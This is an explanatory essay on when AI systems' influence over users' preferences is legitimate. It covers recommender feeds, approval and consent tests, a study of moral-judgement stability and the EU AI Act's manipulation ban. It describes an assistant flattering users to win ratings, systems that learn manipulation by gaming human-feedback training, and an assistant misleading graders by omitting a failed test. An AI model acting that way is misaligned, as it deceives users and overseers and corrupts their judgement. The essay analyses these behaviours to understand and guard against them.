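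Two people could come to love folk music in different ways. One might join a monthly folk club out of curiosity and be free to leave at any time. The other might use a music service that gradually replaces jazz with folk because folk listeners stay on longer. They end up with the same taste, so if we considered only results, we would have to treat the two changes alike. On Ammann's account, the first change is legitimate and the second is at least suspect.

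Ammann thinks recommender systems already change users illegitimately, because users take no meaningful part in the change and the order in which a platform presents items makes it harder for them to change course. A future assistant might also make its user easier to predict by narrowing their taste in food until they always ask for a burger and fries.

In a reply, one of the researchers behind the 2022 penalty on preference shifts objects to the post's emphasis on predictability. The researcher argues that most recommenders look only one step ahead, and that the clickbait they favour may make people less predictable later. If feeds make people's viewing more alike, this may be a side effect that does not benefit the system. Ammann largely agrees, and attributes part of the pressure to the businesses that use these systems.

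The distinction between accidental and rewarded influence matters a great deal to a designer who wants to remove an incentive. It matters less under Ammann's test, because a listener whose taste narrowed by accident had no more say in the change than one whose taste was narrowed by a system that was rewarded for narrowing it.

The test is too strict because it rules out ordinary changes that few people would object to. Someone who moves to a fishing village may come to love boats without trying to. A drug for depression can change what patients care about through a process they don't control. A weaker test would require only that people could stop or reverse the change if they wanted to, but the influence may also have changed whether they want to.

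### Approval before and after

Endorsement, a person's approval of a change in themselves, seems a fair test because it leaves the judgement to that person, who can endorse the change before it happens, afterwards, or both.

| | Approves afterwards | Disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved beforehand** | A listener who set out to love difficult music | Derek, who wanted to be a poet and came to dislike the life |
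| **Disapproved beforehand** | Bob the conspiracy theorist, and a child who hated reading lessons but now loves books | The addict in Parfit's first drug case |

Approval alone can't distinguish Bob's corruption from the child's growth, because Bob and the child each approve of the change only afterward. If later approval is enough, both changes are legitimate, and if earlier approval is necessary, neither is. Pettigrew's test for nudges requires approval at both times, so it rejects the child's reading lessons along with Bob's corruption.

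Later approval is also weak evidence when the influence could have produced it. Suppose that half of the changes an app causes are good for its users. 95 per cent of people approve after a good change, and 90 per cent approve after a bad one, because the app has also changed what they approve of. A person's approval then raises the probability that their change was good from 50 per cent to only 51. If 30 per cent approved of bad changes, the probability would rise to 76 per cent.

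Training a system on approval can make approval weaker evidence that a change was good, because it can increase the share of people who approve of bad changes. Disapproval keeps more of its value as evidence, since a person who regrets a change does so despite the influence. But a company that waits for regret will miss everyone who has fully accepted the change. Sharma and colleagues missed such people when they looked for distorted values in conversations.

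*Informed consent* avoids this problem if people give it before the influence begins. A patient who starts treatment for a fear of spiders can know its aim, its method and the usual result. A person who installs a new AI app can't know as much, because its developers may not know which methods of influence it will learn in training. If the person asks the app's assistant about the risks, the answer may itself influence their decision, and many medical ethicists hold that consent obtained by manipulation isn't valid.

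Agreeing to an aim doesn't mean agreeing to every method of achieving it. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Irving may be justified, and may even have supported her autonomy, but helping her without manipulation would have been better.

*Preferences about one's own preferences* can be more specific. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, have its recommender consider the answers, and later ask whether they approve of any change. The answers would come from the users themselves, but a platform that earns money from their time has a reason to ignore what they say.

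The answers can also drift. Someone who wanted to spend 10 hours a month on the platform in January may want to spend 25 by December, and the feed may have caused the change. Keeping to the January answer forever would lock the person in. The platform could instead show people their old answers, so that they at least notice the change and can ask themselves whether they intended it.

*Reversibility* limits the harm from mistakes, but it doesn't show that a change is legitimate. Bob would return to his original views if the conspiracy videos stopped, so his conversion is reversible, but he no longer wants to reverse it. Learning to read is almost impossible to reverse, and that is no reason to object to it. Time away from a service would be a better check than a button for leaving it. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks used it less afterwards, which suggests that at least some of them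 had second thoughts. Still, a preference that survives a break may only show that the influence was strong.

*Judges who have never used the system* avoid the circularity, since the system hasn't changed them. They can check whether an assistant's claims were true and whether it left out important evidence. They are worse at judging tastes, because someone who has never learned to appreciate difficult music is poorly placed to say whether learning was worth the trouble. Judges who read a user's conversations with an assistant also read its arguments, and may be persuaded by them too.

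The reply to Ammann's post favours the natural-shift objective, which uses the preferences people would have had without the system. The reply concedes that this objective might prevent some good changes, but argues that it would at least limit how bad the system's effects could be.

### A change of mind or just noise

These checks assume that someone can tell when a person's judgement has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) tested how stable moral judgements are when people face the same choice several times. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited, how much alcohol they drank before diagnosis, and how many years of life a transplant would add.

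Of 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three of five sessions. The sessions ran over up to two weeks, and each contained 60 comparisons. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled so that people wouldn't remember the cases.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. They changed their answers least when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more when they found a case hard, took more facts into account, or thought for longer. The changes were not purely random, since carelessness alone would hardly make people who took their time change their answers more.

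Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. They then divided people into four groups by whether their answers and their models were each more or less stable than the median.

| Answers to repeated cases | Model of the person's choices | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
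| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer facts |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer facts, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many facts but changed how much each one counted |

The differences affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. Neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate that was on average 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. In three of four comparisons, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as time passed after training.

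The data don't show which changes an AI system ought to follow, because the same choices fit two explanations. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons. This would help in a kidney survey, but a user who has discussed a question with an assistant for weeks may give reasons that came from the assistant.

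The researchers weren't trying to change anyone's mind, so the figures indicate how much answers to hard moral questions vary on their own. If a company found that 15 per cent of its users' answers to such questions had changed after two weeks with an assistant, it couldn't attribute the change to the assistant without a comparison group. The choices were hypothetical and the participants were not doctors, so the rate could be quite different for decisions with real consequences. Two weeks is also a short time for a moral view to develop.

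### What European law forbids

Legislators have had to draw a line without an agreed definition of manipulation. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions, all of which must be met:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
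2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* draw on several of the philosophical tests. They describe manipulative techniques as ones that undermine people's autonomy and free choice, often by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a chatbot that nagged its users could in principle break the law.

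The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The guidelines, which cite *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Williams and colleagues produced this problem in their simulations. The ban doesn't cover a system whose manipulative behaviour is incidental, as long as its provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm.

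Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The guidelines call for a narrow reading of the bans, partly because the penalties are so severe. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains, however, that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

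The requirement of significant harm leaves out most of the changes that are hardest to judge. An assistant that encouraged a vulnerable user to take drugs could well meet it, but a service that turned a jazz lover into a folk lover would not. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that small harms can add up. An evening of unwanted scrolling may only keep someone from doing the laundry, but the time lost over a lifetime could be years.

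A neighbouring rule, Article 5(1)(b), bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Gullibility isn't on that list, so the simulated users whom Williams and colleagues described as gullible would be covered only if their gullibility came from one of the listed causes.

The law doesn't depend on which preferences are really a person's own, but it still needs a baseline, because it refers to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. Companies may study manipulative techniques in the laboratory before a product reaches the market, but this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which are the most likely to show how a system affects its users.

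### Five cases compared

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it often matters less to define manipulation than to identify what is objectionable about a particular influence. The tests can be used in this way, as a list of possible objections, on five cases:

- A teacher explains fractions to a pupil who would rather be elsewhere.
- A therapist treats a patient's fear of flying by a method they have agreed on.
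- An advertiser sells a soft drink with pictures of friends on a beach.
- An assistant trained on ratings tells a user that they were right in a quarrel, whatever happened.
- An assistant gives an accurate account of its code, faults included, to the person who will grade it.

| Test | Teacher | Therapist | Advertiser | Flattering assistant | Explaining assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | No | No | Partly | Often | No |
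| Does it get round reason? | No | Partly, since practice reduces the fear | Yes, on the looser version | Yes | No |
| Does it disregard whether the person gets good reasons? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which of incentive, intent, covertness and harm are present? | Intent | Incentive and intent | Incentive and intent, with some covertness | Incentive and often covertness; intent and harm vary | Incentive, possibly intent |
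| Does the person take an active part? | Not much | Yes | Not much | In asking, but not in being flattered | Yes, by testing the code |
| Would they approve beforehand? | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| Would they approve afterwards? | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Probably, unless they noticed | Yes, if the tests agree |
| Would Article 5(1)(a) ban an AI system that did this? | No | No | Only if significant harm were likely | Only if significant harm were likely | No |

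The therapist does well because the patient chose the aim, understands the method and can stop. The teacher does worse on consent and participation, yet most people accept compulsory maths lessons, partly because outsiders can confirm that the lessons are true and useful. A company can't defend itself this way if it changes its users' taste in videos and says they will be grateful later.

The flattering assistant does badly on most of the tests but may do well on later approval, the test closest to what its training measured. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore see only the favourable result. Telling the user that the assistant would have sided with anyone is a useful check, because the approval might then disappear.

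The explaining assistant has an incentive to raise its grade, and even an accurate explanation can be harmful. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that a person can manipulate with the truth, for example by mentioning recent plane crashes to keep someone from boarding a plane. An assistant could likewise describe nine tests that its code passes and leave out a tenth that it fails. To check whether the explanation misleads graders, a developer can show it to one grader and not to another, run the code, and see whose score was closer to how well the code works. If the assistant had written a poem and explained why it was worth enjoying, the two graders might also disagree, but the developer couldn't run the poem to see whose score was closer.
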